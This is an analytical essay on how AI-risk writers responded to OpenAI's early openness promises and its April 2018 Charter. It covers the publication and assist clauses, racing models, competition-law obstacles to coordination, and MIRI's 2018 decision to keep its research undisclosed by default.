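# How AI-risk critics reacted to OpenAI's 2018 Charter and the staged release of GPT-2

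## What AI-risk writers objected to in OpenAI's openness, 2015–2017

OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory whose founders promised to give their work away. In April 2018 it published a Charter, a short statement of principles. In it, OpenAI said it expected to publish less and pledged to stop competing with a safety-minded project that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that writes text, and withheld the full version for fear of misuse.

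In these years, openness advocates, who hold that researchers should publish AI papers, code and trained models by default, thought OpenAI was not open enough. AI-risk critics, the writers and researchers who fear catastrophe from advanced AI, had thought it too open from its first week. Whether the Charter and the staged release of GPT-2 conceded anything to the AI-risk critics depends on what those critics had asked for and on what OpenAI had promised, which was less definite than its name suggested.

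### The promise and its qualifications

OpenAI (2015) said in its founding statement that it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts or code, and share any patents with the world. It wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". Donors had committed $1 billion, and the investor Sam Altman and the industrialist Elon Musk were co-chairs.

The co-chairs went further in a launch interview with the journalist Steven Levy, which Scott Alexander quoted at length in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex. Altman wanted AI "freely available to everyone". He expected OpenAI's systems to surpass human intelligence and said anything the group developed would be open to all. Levy asked whether this would also empower a Dr. Evil. Altman answered that most humans are good, and that many AIs would contain the occasional bad actor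 better than one vastly powerful AI could. The founders were therefore presenting openness as a safety measure, and this claim alarmed people who had thought about AI risk for longer.

OpenAI's staff were more guarded. Within a couple of weeks Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher, said that the laboratory shared its work by default but was not obliged to share everything, and that its name was in that sense a misnomer. In January 2016 the team took questions on Reddit, in a session that Futurism edited and republished, and one reader asked what would happen if openness and safety conflicted. Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer, replied that only the mission of benefiting humanity was "immutable", that everything else was a tactic, and that safety would come first if it could not be reconciled with openness. Ilya Sutskever, the research director, said that the "Open" in the name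 meant that everyone should benefit from the fruits of AI.

In private the founders had gone further. Altman told Musk in November 2015, before the launch, that the bylaws would require the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity. On 2 January 2016 a correspondent sent Musk a link to Alexander's essay and asked for his counter-arguments. Musk forwarded the message to Sutskever, who summarised the essay's argument and largely accepted it. In his reply, which OpenAI (2024) published during a lawsuit that Musk had brought, Sutskever wrote that as they got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open", and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still thought it right to share everything for the time being, because that helped with recruitment, and Musk answered "Yup".

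By June 2016 the official wording had also changed. OpenAI (2016) described its mission as building safe AI and spreading AI's benefits as widely and evenly as possible, and a laboratory can spread benefits without publishing its code.

### What a laboratory can be open about

Much of the quarrel came from using one word for several things. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, the first academic treatment of the question that he knew of, distinguished openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. For the events of 2018 and 2019 a slightly different list is more useful:

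- Papers explain a method. The reader still has to write the program and find the data and computers to train it.
- Code saves the reader the programming. Training still costs money.
- Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever has them can run and modify the model without paying to train it. Bostrom's list has no separate entry for them.
- Safety research covers methods for keeping a system under control, which a laboratory can publish while it keeps the system itself private.
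- Capabilities and plans are what a laboratory's systems can do and what it means to build next.
- Benefits are the products, the profits and perhaps a say in how people use the technology.

AI-risk critics did not object to every aspect of OpenAI's openness. In *Clopen AI*, Viktoriya Krakovna (2016) asked which aspects of AI research should be open and which closed. She reported disagreement both within and outside the AI safety community, and thought the fear of concentrated power over AGI was justified.

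### Capability in careless hands

Alexander posted his essay on Slate Star Codex six days after the launch. It imagines two researchers. Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could escape control and destroy humanity, and he will test his own for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral wants to finish first and would win a fair race because he skips the tests. The hope had always been that the best researchers would side with Dr. Good and give him an advantage. But if Dr. Good discovers the basic principles and posts them online before building anything, Dr. Amoral can download them, build an AI and turn it on. Alexander concluded that when research is open, the most careless person in the world determines how fast AI is developed.

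Alexander worried less about malice than about carelessness. He thought that if Dr. Evil could steer a superintelligent AI, that would already be more control than anyone had a right to expect. He allowed that AI might advance very quickly and stay obedient, but even then he saw no reason to give Dr. Evil the research.

His argument rests on two stated assumptions. One is a hard takeoff, a jump from animal-level to far beyond human ability within weeks or months, which would leave no time for everyone to acquire an AI and keep everyone else's in check. The other is that the control problem, getting a powerful system to do what its designers meant, is difficult, since good behaviour in a weak system may not last as the system grows stronger. He granted that OpenAI's plan made sense if progress turned out slow and control easy. But the harms it guarded against, such as a software monopoly or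 better AIs for the rich, seemed to him far less serious than extinction.

Bill Hibbard's *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) replied directly to Alexander. Hibbard wanted to turn public opinion against secret, large-scale AI projects. A more damaging reply is that Alexander's argument depends on hardware. His Dr. Amoral has a supercomputer, and Sutskever, restating the argument for Musk, said the unscrupulous builder would need an overwhelming amount of hardware. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, argued in 2017 that access to that year's results would matter little to who could do frontier research later, compared with access to computers and skilled people. I find this fairly persuasive for the papers of 2016.

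 It is weaker for trained weights, which spare whoever takes them the cost of training.

### The lead that pays for safety

Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, had a related worry that didn't assume a Dr. Amoral at the start. He argued that if every developer has the same algorithms and code, they differ only in computing power and data, so more of them reach the final stage at about the same time. This creates race dynamics, in which rival developers are under pressure to cut safety work for fear of coming second.

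His example is a control method that takes six months to design and test once the rest of the system works. A developer with a year's lead can spend the six months and still be first, but one with a month's lead would fall behind somebody less careful. Similarly, if safety measures slow a system down, say by a factor of a hundred, only a developer with a comfortable lead can use them and stay ahead. More competitors also make it more likely that one of them will go ahead without safeguards, and harder for all of them to agree not to.

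Bostrom also sketched a model, which he called too simple to be realistic, of how secrecy produces a lead. Suppose an AI needs *k* key ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate *r* per year. Someone working alone for *y* years finds a given idea with probability *p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*), and all of them with probability *p^k*. A team of *n* people who pool their results finds a given idea with probability *q* = 1 − e^(−*rny*), so it is (*q*/*p*)^*k* times as likely as the lone researcher to find them all. If *ry* = 0.1 and the team has ten people, it is about 6.6 times as likely to succeed when one idea is missing, and about 290 times as likely when three are missing. If everyone publishes and only the last idea remains to be found, the team loses most of that advantage.

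He was no enemy of openness, though. In the near term he thought almost any increase in it desirable. For the long term he granted it several benefits:

- Outsiders can check a project's safety work, and safety probably needs them more than performance does, because it is easier to fool oneself about whether a system is safe than about whether it works.
- Outside researchers may also care more about the public good than insiders do.
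- Openness about capabilities gives governments and everyone else time to prepare.
- A small group becomes less likely to monopolise AI, which was Musk's own argument.
- Developers who expect to share the gains even if they lose have less reason to put speed before safety.

Musk hoped that many AIs would keep one another in check, but Bostrom pointed out that systems built from the same public code might all have the same flaw. He tentatively concluded that openness about safety methods and goals is plausibly good, while openness about code, science and possibly capabilities could leave the leading developer unable to slow down. His argument supports selective publication and gives little support to general secrecy.

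### A second strong laboratory

In 2017 the blogger Ben Hoffman cited both earlier pieces in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* and added an objection that applied whether or not OpenAI published its research. He wrote that DeepMind, the London laboratory owned by Google, had been far enough ahead of everyone else to stop and check its work before doing something dangerous. OpenAI was now a credible close competitor, which he argued increased whatever risk DeepMind had posed alone.

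Each team trusts itself more than the other, so each has a reason to skip some safety steps and finish before the other does something reckless. When one team hurries, the other notices and hurries too, which can happen even if both are sincere about safety throughout.

The founders' emails, which became public through Musk's lawsuit, partly support this. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

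Hoffman's view that the field had one leader was less well supported. Commenters on his post listed Google Brain, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu, all of which had serious research groups before OpenAI existed, and Hoffman conceded he might have been misled about DeepMind's standing. Another commenter, Andrew Schreiber, thought DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, had done far more to start a race by beating the Korean champion Lee Sedol 4–1.

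Christiano replied that coordination is harder among more groups, but he thought one more group with good enough intentions was nearly as likely to help as to harm. He asked whether someone in Musk's position, who expected Google and DeepMind to act destructively, would really stay out because an extra competitor makes things worse, all else equal. He thought the real disagreement was over whether OpenAI would be more committed than its rivals to making AI go well, which outsiders could not check in 2017.

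### Money and talent drawn from alignment

Hoffman thought it more likely that neither laboratory was yet working on anything close to superintelligence. In that case there was no dangerous race, and publishing the results was a public good. His complaint then was that OpenAI, by presenting ordinary AI research as a way to reach safe superintelligence, drew resources away from groups that worked directly on alignment (making an AI's goals match human ones), such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California and Bostrom's institute.

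Hoffman's main evidence was that the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder of work on AI risk, had just made its biggest grant ever to OpenAI, in return for a board seat for Open Philanthropy's director, Holden Karnofsky. The grant was larger than its recent grants to MIRI, Bostrom's institute and two other AI safety organisations combined. Hoffman added that Open Philanthropy did not think OpenAI was short of money. He said it was buying influence, which would also take up Karnofsky's time. He also said that newcomers worried about AI would find that the field's public face was a laboratory that mostly made AI more capable.

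Sarah Constantin, commenting on the post, feared that if the most visible "AI safety" employer treated safety as a branch of machine learning, able people would conclude that the problem was easy and compatible with a normal career. She thought it needed new fields of mathematics or computer science. Christiano admitted that OpenAI was not then investing much in alignment, but he argued that work on aligning machine-learning systems was worth trying thoroughly before anything more exotic. Jeffrey Ladish, another commenter, argued that AI researchers would listen to safety advice from people who had made real advances in their field, and that MIRI could not provide that credibility. How large the diversion was depends on what one thinks alignment requires, which the two sides disagreed about.

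### What would have answered each objection

Publishing less would partly address Alexander's and Bostrom's objections. Alexander had ended his essay with the modest hope that OpenAI's leaders had "a process for deciding which results not to share too quickly". Bostrom's analysis supports a more selective policy of withholding code and technical results that would help competitors catch up, while continuing to publish safety research. That policy would work only if other laboratories did not soon publish the same results and the leading laboratory used its lead to work on safety.

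It was also unclear how much such a policy would change. One commenter on Hoffman's post said in 2017 that everyone he had talked to who was close to the matter agreed that OpenAI was open in name only. Another pointed out that Sutskever and Brockman had already said they would not release dangerous work. Hoffman called this "strategic ambiguity". He gave little weight to hints from insiders and thought critics should take OpenAI's public promises at face value. In his view, a written commitment to publish less would be worth having even if the staff had always believed in it.

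Secrecy would not have answered his objection about racing. If OpenAI had kept its research secret, it would still have hired the same researchers and competed just as hard with DeepMind, which would have had the same reason to hurry. To meet that objection, the two labs would have had to agree to slow down together, or one would have had to stand aside, as OpenAI's Charter later promised to do under certain conditions. To meet the objection about diverting money and talent, OpenAI would have had to put far more of its own staff and budget into alignment, or stop presenting its other research as safety work.

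## What the Charter of April 2018 promised

OpenAI published the Charter on 9 April 2018. It fits on a page and has four headings: broadly distributed benefits, long-term safety, technical leadership and cooperative orientation. In a preface, OpenAI described it as a strategy refined over two years with feedback from "many people internal and external to OpenAI". OpenAI did not name the outsiders, so readers could not tell whether they included any AI-risk critics.

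The founders' emails show a little of the thinking behind the Charter. On 31 January 2018 Brockman sent Musk a plan for OpenAI's next three years. He called the "moral high ground" OpenAI's biggest tool, and wanted the laboratory to make clear that it would not destroy the world in "a down-to-the-wire race" to build safe AGI. OpenAI published a similar pledge ten weeks later. Brockman was clearly thinking about reputation, but he also wrote that it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies. On 2 April Altman sent Musk a nearly final text, and Musk replied "Sounds fine" within the hour. That draft defined AGI by economically valuable creative work, but OpenAI dropped the word "creative" before publication.

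On 18 April Jack Clark, OpenAI's strategy and communications director, testified to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives and submitted all the Charter's clauses. In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2018) told the members that the Charter committed OpenAI to a set of principles. He wanted it to become easier and more acceptable for companies to commit publicly to standards, and hoped that norms agreed within the field could later become templates for law. OpenAI presented the Charter to legislators as a commitment, so it is fair to examine it as one.

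### Benefits and safety research

Under the first heading, OpenAI promised to use any influence it gained over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all, and to avoid enabling uses that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power. At OpenAI's launch, Altman had said that anything it developed would be open to all. The Charter's promise was instead about results. This partly answers Alexander's objection to putting powerful AI in careless hands, because a laboratory that must avoid enabling harm can't release everything it develops.

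But the two halves of the promise can conflict. Releasing a powerful system might enable harm, and withholding it might concentrate power. OpenAI did not say which danger would take priority.

The section on long-term safety opens with a commitment to do the research needed to make AGI safe and to get other developers to adopt that research. This partly answers Hoffman's complaint that OpenAI drew money and talent away from alignment. However, the Charter contains no budget, headcount or share of effort for this work, so outsiders could not use it to check how much OpenAI was investing. In his January plan, Brockman wanted more effort on safety, but he also believed OpenAI was on course to solve the problem, "at least in broad strokes", within three years. That would not have reassured critics such as Constantin, who feared that OpenAI would make alignment look easy.

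### The publication clause

OpenAI said under the Charter's last heading that it published most of its AI research, but expected safety and security concerns to "reduce our traditional publishing in the future" and to make sharing research on safety, policy and standards more important. This clause came closer than any other to what the critics had asked for. It separated those kinds of research from the rest in nearly the way Bostrom's analysis had favoured.

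But the wording is a forecast, and OpenAI could have kept publishing everything for years, or stopped publishing technical work the next day, without breaking it. It set no date and no test for deciding which results to withhold, and did not describe the decision process Alexander had hoped for. Clark came a little closer to giving a test when he told Congress that developers should think twice before releasing anything that others could trivially repurpose for harm.

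OpenAI also gave safety and security as its only reasons for expecting to publish less, although its leaders had heard a competitive reason two months earlier. In January Karpathy, who had by then left for Tesla, wrote to Musk that a laboratory which could not seriously compete with Google but kept publishing might be helping Google "for free". Musk forwarded the email to Sutskever and Brockman, commenting that Karpathy was exactly right. The emails do not show why OpenAI wrote the clause. An outsider who sees only that a paper is missing also cannot tell whether OpenAI withheld it for safety or for competitive advantage. The difference matters because, according to Bostrom, secrecy helps only if the laboratory uses the lead it gains to work on safety, and OpenAI did not promise to do that.

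### Staying at the cutting edge

The clause on technical leadership commits OpenAI to being the strong second laboratory that Hoffman had objected to. OpenAI wrote that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to deal with AGI's effects on society, and that advocacy on policy and safety would not be enough. Ladish had defended OpenAI on similar grounds. This argument about influence is reasonable, but it does not address Hoffman's point about racing.

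Brockman's January plan shows some of what staying at the cutting edge involved. He wanted custom AI hardware, a massive data centre and the best software team, and he hoped OpenAI would grow from about 40 people at the beginning of 2017 to 900 at the end of 2020. A competitor who saw that growth would have had good reason to speed up.

OpenAI can consistently promise to compete hard now and stop later. But the better it competes, the more likely it is to be about even with its rival when the time comes to stop. By then it will also have many more employees and backers who would rather continue.

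### The terms of the assist clause

In the Charter's section on long-term safety, OpenAI pledged to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. OpenAI said it was worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race that left no time for adequate precautions. It would settle the details in case-by-case agreements, and a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

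In this clause, OpenAI accepted the critics' premise about race dynamics and offered to give up something valuable. The clause only partly addresses Hoffman's argument, since it covers only the final stage of the race he was describing. Even at that stage, how much OpenAI is offering depends on terms it left open.

OpenAI did not define "value-aligned" or "safety-conscious", or appoint anyone to decide which projects qualified, so by default it would judge its own competitor. If it trusted itself more than its rival, as Hoffman expected, it would tend to find the rival not quite careful enough, and the pledge would not apply. The condition is reasonable, because helping a reckless project to finish first would be worse than competing with it. But it means that the clause gives no protection against Alexander's Dr. Amoral, and helps only where two fairly responsible laboratories each recognise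 that the other is responsible.

The trigger is looser than the figure in it suggests. The Charter calls it "typical" and says it "might" be the one that applies, so OpenAI could choose another. It also depends on a forecast, and OpenAI did not say who would make it. Clark told Congress in the same month that the field lacked many of the basic inputs needed to measure AI and predict its course. By 2026 critics were arguing that the trigger had been met.

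Suppose, hypothetically, that a careful rival puts its own chance of building AGI within two years at 55%, while OpenAI, which has seen only the rival's public results, puts it at 40%. The threshold is anything above 50%, so they disagree about whether OpenAI should stop competing. Both may be honest, since the rival knows things that OpenAI doesn't. But each has reason to distrust the other's estimate, because the rival gains if OpenAI withdraws and OpenAI would prefer to continue. Averaging the estimates gives 47.5%, which is still too low to require OpenAI to stop. The rival could share its unpublished work, but it would then be giving its best results to a competitor that hasn't yet agreed to stop. If OpenAI is persuaded after six months, the two will already have raced for a quarter of the two years.

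The words "before we do" are also a problem. If both laboratories have a 55% chance of success, neither is clearly ahead, and each can say that the other should give way. The clause has no rule for a close race, when the pressure to cut back on safety is greatest.

It is also unclear what "assist" would require. *AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021), a study of how competition law affects cooperation on AI safety, lists several possibilities. OpenAI could merge with the leading project or form a joint venture with it. It could also act alone, by slowing its own work, dismissing researchers or moving them to safety work. OpenAI's later strategy statement, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, describes the clause as being about assisting others "to advance safety" instead of racing with them, which is a narrower task than helping a rival finish its AGI.

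### Who could hold OpenAI to it

No rival signed the Charter, and OpenAI named nobody outside the laboratory who could enforce it. OpenAI wrote that its primary fiduciary duty, or duty to act in another's interest, was "to humanity", but humanity is too large a group to bring a complaint if OpenAI kept competing.

The Charter had more force inside OpenAI. The Next Web (2020) cited the journalist Karen Hao's finding that OpenAI tied employees' pay to how well they adhered to it. In March 2019 Altman sent Musk a draft announcement of a new company that would take outside investment under the control of the non-profit's board. According to the draft, all investors and employees signed agreements putting the company's obligation to the Charter first, even if it cost them their financial stake. Such agreements would make it easier for OpenAI to stand aside, because investors would have been warned,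 but they don't oblige it to do so. That decision would rest with the leadership and the board, who would also interpret "value-aligned" and estimate the rival's chances.

If OpenAI had plainly broken the pledge, its reputation with staff and the public might still have suffered. But the vaguer the pledge's trigger, the harder it is to show a breach.

### When standing aside would make a race safer

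*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which predates OpenAI, helps show when such a pledge would matter. It models *n* teams competing to build the first AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

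A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The team does not mind who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

In the first case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to the team, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. But it also raises the risk of disaster in the races it would have won anyway, which loses it *ε*/*n*. The gain and loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), so teams take fewer precautions when there are more of them or there is more enmity between them. If *μ* is at least *en*, every team chooses total safety.

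When a laboratory withdraws, *n* falls. With *μ* = 0.5 and *e* = 1, the chance of disaster is 90% with five teams and 87.5% with four, so one withdrawal from a crowded field hardly helps. With two teams it is 75%, and if one leaves, the other has nobody to race and can take every precaution. OpenAI's pledge would therefore reduce the risk most in the two-laboratory world Hoffman described, and much less in the crowded field his commenters described.

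The pledge could also work earlier, by lowering enmity. OpenAI said in the Charter's opening lines that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to build safe and beneficial AGI. If it meant this, its *e* towards a careful rival was near 0. Armstrong and colleagues gave every team the same enmity, but they mentioned unequal enmity as a possible refinement, and their rules can be applied to a simple case of it. Suppose there are two teams, with *μ* = 0.5 as before, and the rival has *e* = 1 while OpenAI, after its pledge, has *e* = 0. OpenAI then does best by being safer than the rival by *μ*/3, which lets the rival win seven times out of nine.

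| | OpenAI's safety | Rival's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pledge, both at *e* = 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 75% |
| Sincere pledge that the rival does not believe | 0.42 | 0.25 | 71% |
| Sincere pledge that the rival believes | 0.75 | 0.58 | 38% |

So a pledge by one laboratory can do a lot of good even if no other laboratory joins, but almost all of the benefit depends on the rival believing it. A rival that expects OpenAI to neglect safety will neglect it too. A rival that trusts OpenAI's pledge is likely to win anyway, so it has less to gain from rushing. The Charter's loose wording therefore reduces the benefit by making the pledge harder to believe. The table also overstates what OpenAI promised, because it assumes that OpenAI is indifferent from the start to who wins, while the Charter offers that indifference only near the end, and only to a project OpenAI approves of.

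OpenAI needs to know how close its rival is before it can apply the trigger, but in the model such knowledge usually makes disaster more likely. When all teams know one another's capabilities, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*. For two teams with *μ* = 0.5 and *e* = 1, the chance of disaster rises from 75% to 83%.

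But this is also where a pledge by the second-placed team helps most, because once that team drops out, the leader can measure its lead from the third. If the fourth-placed team left, the lead would stay the same. The leader also has to know in advance that its nearest rival will stand aside. If the promise becomes clear only at the end, the leader will already have skipped its precautions.

### Whether other laboratories could join

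Clark wanted public commitments to become normal in the industry, and judging by the model, a pledge shared by several laboratories would do more than OpenAI's alone. But competition law makes a shared pledge risky. Hua and Belfield, who mainly examined EU law, called the existing clause a "public, unilateral statement", and the EU ban on anti-competitive agreements does not cover a decision that a company really makes alone. If several companies reached an understanding to adopt such a clause, they could breach the ban immediately, even if the clause was never triggered. The fine can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. Hua and Belfield therefore advised OpenAI not to contact competitors to persuade them to follow its example.

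Carrying out the pledge raises the same problem. Competition law is strictest when close competitors cooperate shortly before a product is ready, which is when the trigger would apply. The companies could seek an exemption by showing that users would benefit, but they would have to prove that racing makes AI less safe, and competition lawyers usually assume that rivalry produces better products. They would also have to leave some effective competition in place. The more competitors remain, the more likely the arrangement is to be lawful and the less it does to slow the race. Even settling the dispute between 55% and 40% would be awkward, because competitors who show each other unpublished research results may be breaking the law.

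On this analysis, the safest course is for OpenAI to slow down or move its researchers to safety work, without arranging anything with the leading project. OpenAI would then have stopped competing, but it would hardly be assisting anyone, and it could not make the case-by-case agreements that the Charter mentions.

Hua and Belfield thought enough companies would probably ignore such a clause and keep competing. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's pledge and reports that leading laboratories still fear antitrust scrutiny if they work together on safety. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, has asked regulators for guidance on what the law permits.

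## How AI-risk readers received the Charter in 2018

AI-risk readers wrote little about the Charter in 2018, and most of what they wrote was friendly. They most liked OpenAI's promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. Hardly anyone asked whether OpenAI could be held to that promise.

### April: a hopeful sign and a possible clarification

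Rohin Shah, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, wrote a weekly newsletter on alignment research. In an April issue he listed the Charter first among the week's highlights and said he was "very excited" by it. He saw it as a good sign that the important actors could cooperate in building aligned AI, and especially that they could avoid a competitive race. He quoted only the assist clause and did not comment on the publication clause.

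Shah drew a large conclusion from one laboratory's statement. In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, a pledge like this helps mainly when the rival believes it. Shah, a well-informed outsider, found the pledge believable, but that doesn't show whether DeepMind did.

On LessWrong, a forum used by many people worried about AI risk, a user called wunan posted a link to the Charter on 9 April, the day it came out. One reader found it "pretty encouraging", because a few years earlier OpenAI's goals and its picture of AGI had seemed either dubious or confusing. The reader couldn't remember whether OpenAI had really wanted to give everyone an AGI or whether that was a caricature. The reader thought the new principles at least seemed reasonable, but hadn't followed OpenAI closely enough to know whether it could stick to them.

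Another reader traced the idea of giving everyone an AGI to the interview that Altman and Musk gave at OpenAI's launch, but had never seen OpenAI's staff endorse such a strategy and thought they had always treated openness as conditional. The evidence was the early remarks by Karpathy and Brockman. Karpathy had compared an algorithm that might lead to superintelligence with the gene-editing tool CRISPR, whose ethics scientists had just met to discuss. He said that if OpenAI found such an algorithm, it would "have to talk about it". Brockman had said he could imagine keeping code proprietary if an important collaboration with a company required it, though only as a very rare exception. He had also promised to be open about any change of approach, unless that openness was unsafe.

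If this reader was right, OpenAI gave nothing up in April 2018. It wrote down what its staff already believed and so kept Brockman's promise to announce changes. That seems correct about the staff but less convincing about OpenAI as a whole, because OpenAI retreated from what Altman had promised at the launch while confirming what Brockman and Karpathy had said. A clarification could also be useful to critics, since Hoffman had argued in 2017 that they should go by OpenAI's public promises.

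### June: whether the Charter was meant to appease critics

About two months later, a reader raised the Charter again on LessWrong, in Elo's (2018) *Open Thread June 2018*, a thread for miscellaneous remarks. The reader quoted the assist and publication clauses and thought the Charter "incredibly good and pretty important news". To this reader, it read as very genuine rather than as an attempt "to merely appease critics". But the reader had not seen anyone on LessWrong mention it, wondered whether this enthusiasm was naive, and asked what others thought.

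Of all those who reacted in 2018, this commenter came closest to asking whether OpenAI was making a real concession. The commenter judged mainly by how the text read, which is weak evidence, because a laboratory that only wanted to placate its critics would also have tried to sound sincere. How much OpenAI would have to give up to keep a promise is a better guide. The assist clause would require a very large sacrifice if OpenAI ever had to honour it, but the publication clause would not, because it was only a forecast.

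OpenAI could have believed in a principle and seen that announcing it would be good for its reputation. The commenter also treated these two motives as alternatives. Brockman had shown both in his January plan, which outsiders could not yet read.

The commenter was slightly wrong about the silence, since wunan's link had been on the site since April. But an interested reader had missed it for two months, which suggests that the Charter had received little attention. The request for opinions didn't start a large debate either. Elo's thread drew 22 comments across all subjects. Readers were commenting elsewhere on LessWrong, where a post about monopoly that Constantin published the same day drew 65 comments.

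The silence is hard to interpret. Some readers may have thought the Charter was empty, others may have agreed with it and had nothing to add, and many probably never saw it. Only the first explanation would have given the commenter a reason to feel naive.

A warmer response came from Concerning AI, a podcast about existential risk. The description of its episode *The OpenAI Charter (and Assassination Squads)*, released on 6 July 2018, begins "We love the OpenAI Charter". The hosts promised much more on the topic and warned that the episode "gets pretty dark".

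### December: Larks's review for donors

Larks, a pseudonymous writer who reviewed AI safety organisations for prospective donors each year, discussed the Charter in December 2018. His general views were close to those of the AI-risk critics. He saw a strong case that openness in developing AGI capabilities is bad, and gave no credit to programmes meant to "democratize AI". But he thought openness was clearly the best strategy for much safety research, roughly the same distinction Bostrom had drawn.

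Larks wrote that the Charter seemed to contain what one would want, such as benefit for all and a fiduciary duty to humanity. He found the assist clause the most interesting part, quoted it with its two-year trigger, and called it "very sensible". He did not say why or mention that OpenAI had left the terms loose. He also noted that OpenAI, like MIRI, expected to reduce its conventional publishing.

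Larks's remark is surprisingly short for someone who thought openness about capabilities was harmful. The publication clause should have been good news to Larks, perhaps better news than a pledge that might never come into force, but Larks reported it without praise.

Larks thought highly of OpenAI for other reasons. He judged two of its alignment papers from that year excellent. One was about training an AI on tasks too hard for a person to assess directly, by breaking them into smaller parts. In the other, two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, in the hope that lies are easier to refute than to defend. Larks thought OpenAI had too much money for individual donations to make a difference, but that it could be an excellent place to work. Hoffman and Constantin had feared in 2017 that OpenAI would draw money and able people away from alignment. Larks shared much of their concern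 about AI, but he was now recommending OpenAI as a place to work, apparently more because of its research than its Charter.

### MIRI closes its own research

Larks's comparison with MIRI referred to a policy only a month old. On 22 November 2018, MIRI's leader, Nate Soares (2018), announced in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* that MIRI had made most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

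MIRI was working on what Soares called deconfusion, which means getting to the point where one can think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. He gave several reasons for doing this in private:

- MIRI was in a hurry, and writing for outsiders took time away from research.
- Its half-formed ideas were of little use to other people. Soares compared them to the laboratory notes of Michael Faraday, which physicists could happily ignore until James Clerk Maxwell reduced them to a few equations.
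- A better understanding of alignment might also show people how to build more capable AI.
- Researchers who worried about this last possibility were avoiding whole lines of thought. They reported that they could think more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared.

Soares used two examples from mathematics to explain the risk that publishing alignment research would advance AI capabilities. Interval arithmetic uses a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number, so the user knows how large the error can be, but its discovery did not make ordinary calculations faster. If alignment research is like interval arithmetic, MIRI should spread its results as widely as possible. Probability theory cannot recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to how people discovered the machine-learning methods that can. If alignment research is like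 probability theory, publishing it might speed up the development of the systems MIRI feared.

Soares thought it very hard to know in advance which kind of insight one has, so he favoured caution and possibly very long delays. He accepted that secrecy would matter less if AGI was already close, since MIRI's theories would then have little time to influence anyone's work on capabilities. But MIRI's staff disagreed about how close AGI was, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI came soon.

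Larks was right that OpenAI and MIRI both expected to publish less, but OpenAI still published most of its research and had only forecast a change, while MIRI had already stopped publishing by default. They also disagreed about what to hold back. In the Charter, OpenAI expected sharing safety research to become more important. MIRI was withholding safety research because it doubted that anyone could reliably separate it from capabilities research. If Soares was right about this, it is harder than it looks to follow OpenAI's planned policy or Bostrom's advice to share safety methods and hold back code and technical results.

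The disagreement may be smaller than this suggests. Rob Bensinger (2018) linked to the announcement on LessWrong under the title *On MIRI's new research directions*, and a reader called rk asked whether one could support both MIRI's view and Christiano's. Work on the basic nature of intelligence might need caution because it could bring AGI closer, while work on aligning systems like those that already existed might be safe to publish because it could not contribute much to a fundamentally new kind of AI. On this view, OpenAI's alignment team could be right to publish its papers and MIRI right to keep its theories private. Soares himself described Christiano, who was at OpenAI, as a top-tier researcher working directly on the core problems.

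Soares also allowed for something like the assist clause. MIRI might share its early ideas with a project that approached it with a commitment to the common good, a proper sense of security and a strong interest in this kind of research. Like OpenAI, MIRI would have to judge for itself whether a project qualified.

### What secrecy costs the people who want safety

Soares expected the drawbacks to be substantial. MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers, get less useful criticism from visitors and other scientists, and do less to speed up alignment work elsewhere. Donors would find it harder to know whether its work deserved support.

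Readers of Bensinger's link mostly accepted the reasons for the policy but regretted its drawbacks. Ben Pace thought it was quite sensible for making research progress but very bad for outreach and building the field. (According to *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update*, MIRI later turned towards policy work and outreach.) Davidmanheim recognised the problem from biosecurity, where people avoid publicly discussing how to prevent an attack in case it gives somebody ideas.

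Others considered who would lose by it. TurnTrout, who planned a dissertation on limiting what an AI tries to do, expected to be frustrated if he ended up rediscovering what MIRI already knew. Donald Hobson worried about young people who might work at MIRI in five years and were reading its papers to prepare. He suggested that MIRI post rough notes on a subject once it was confident the subject was safe.

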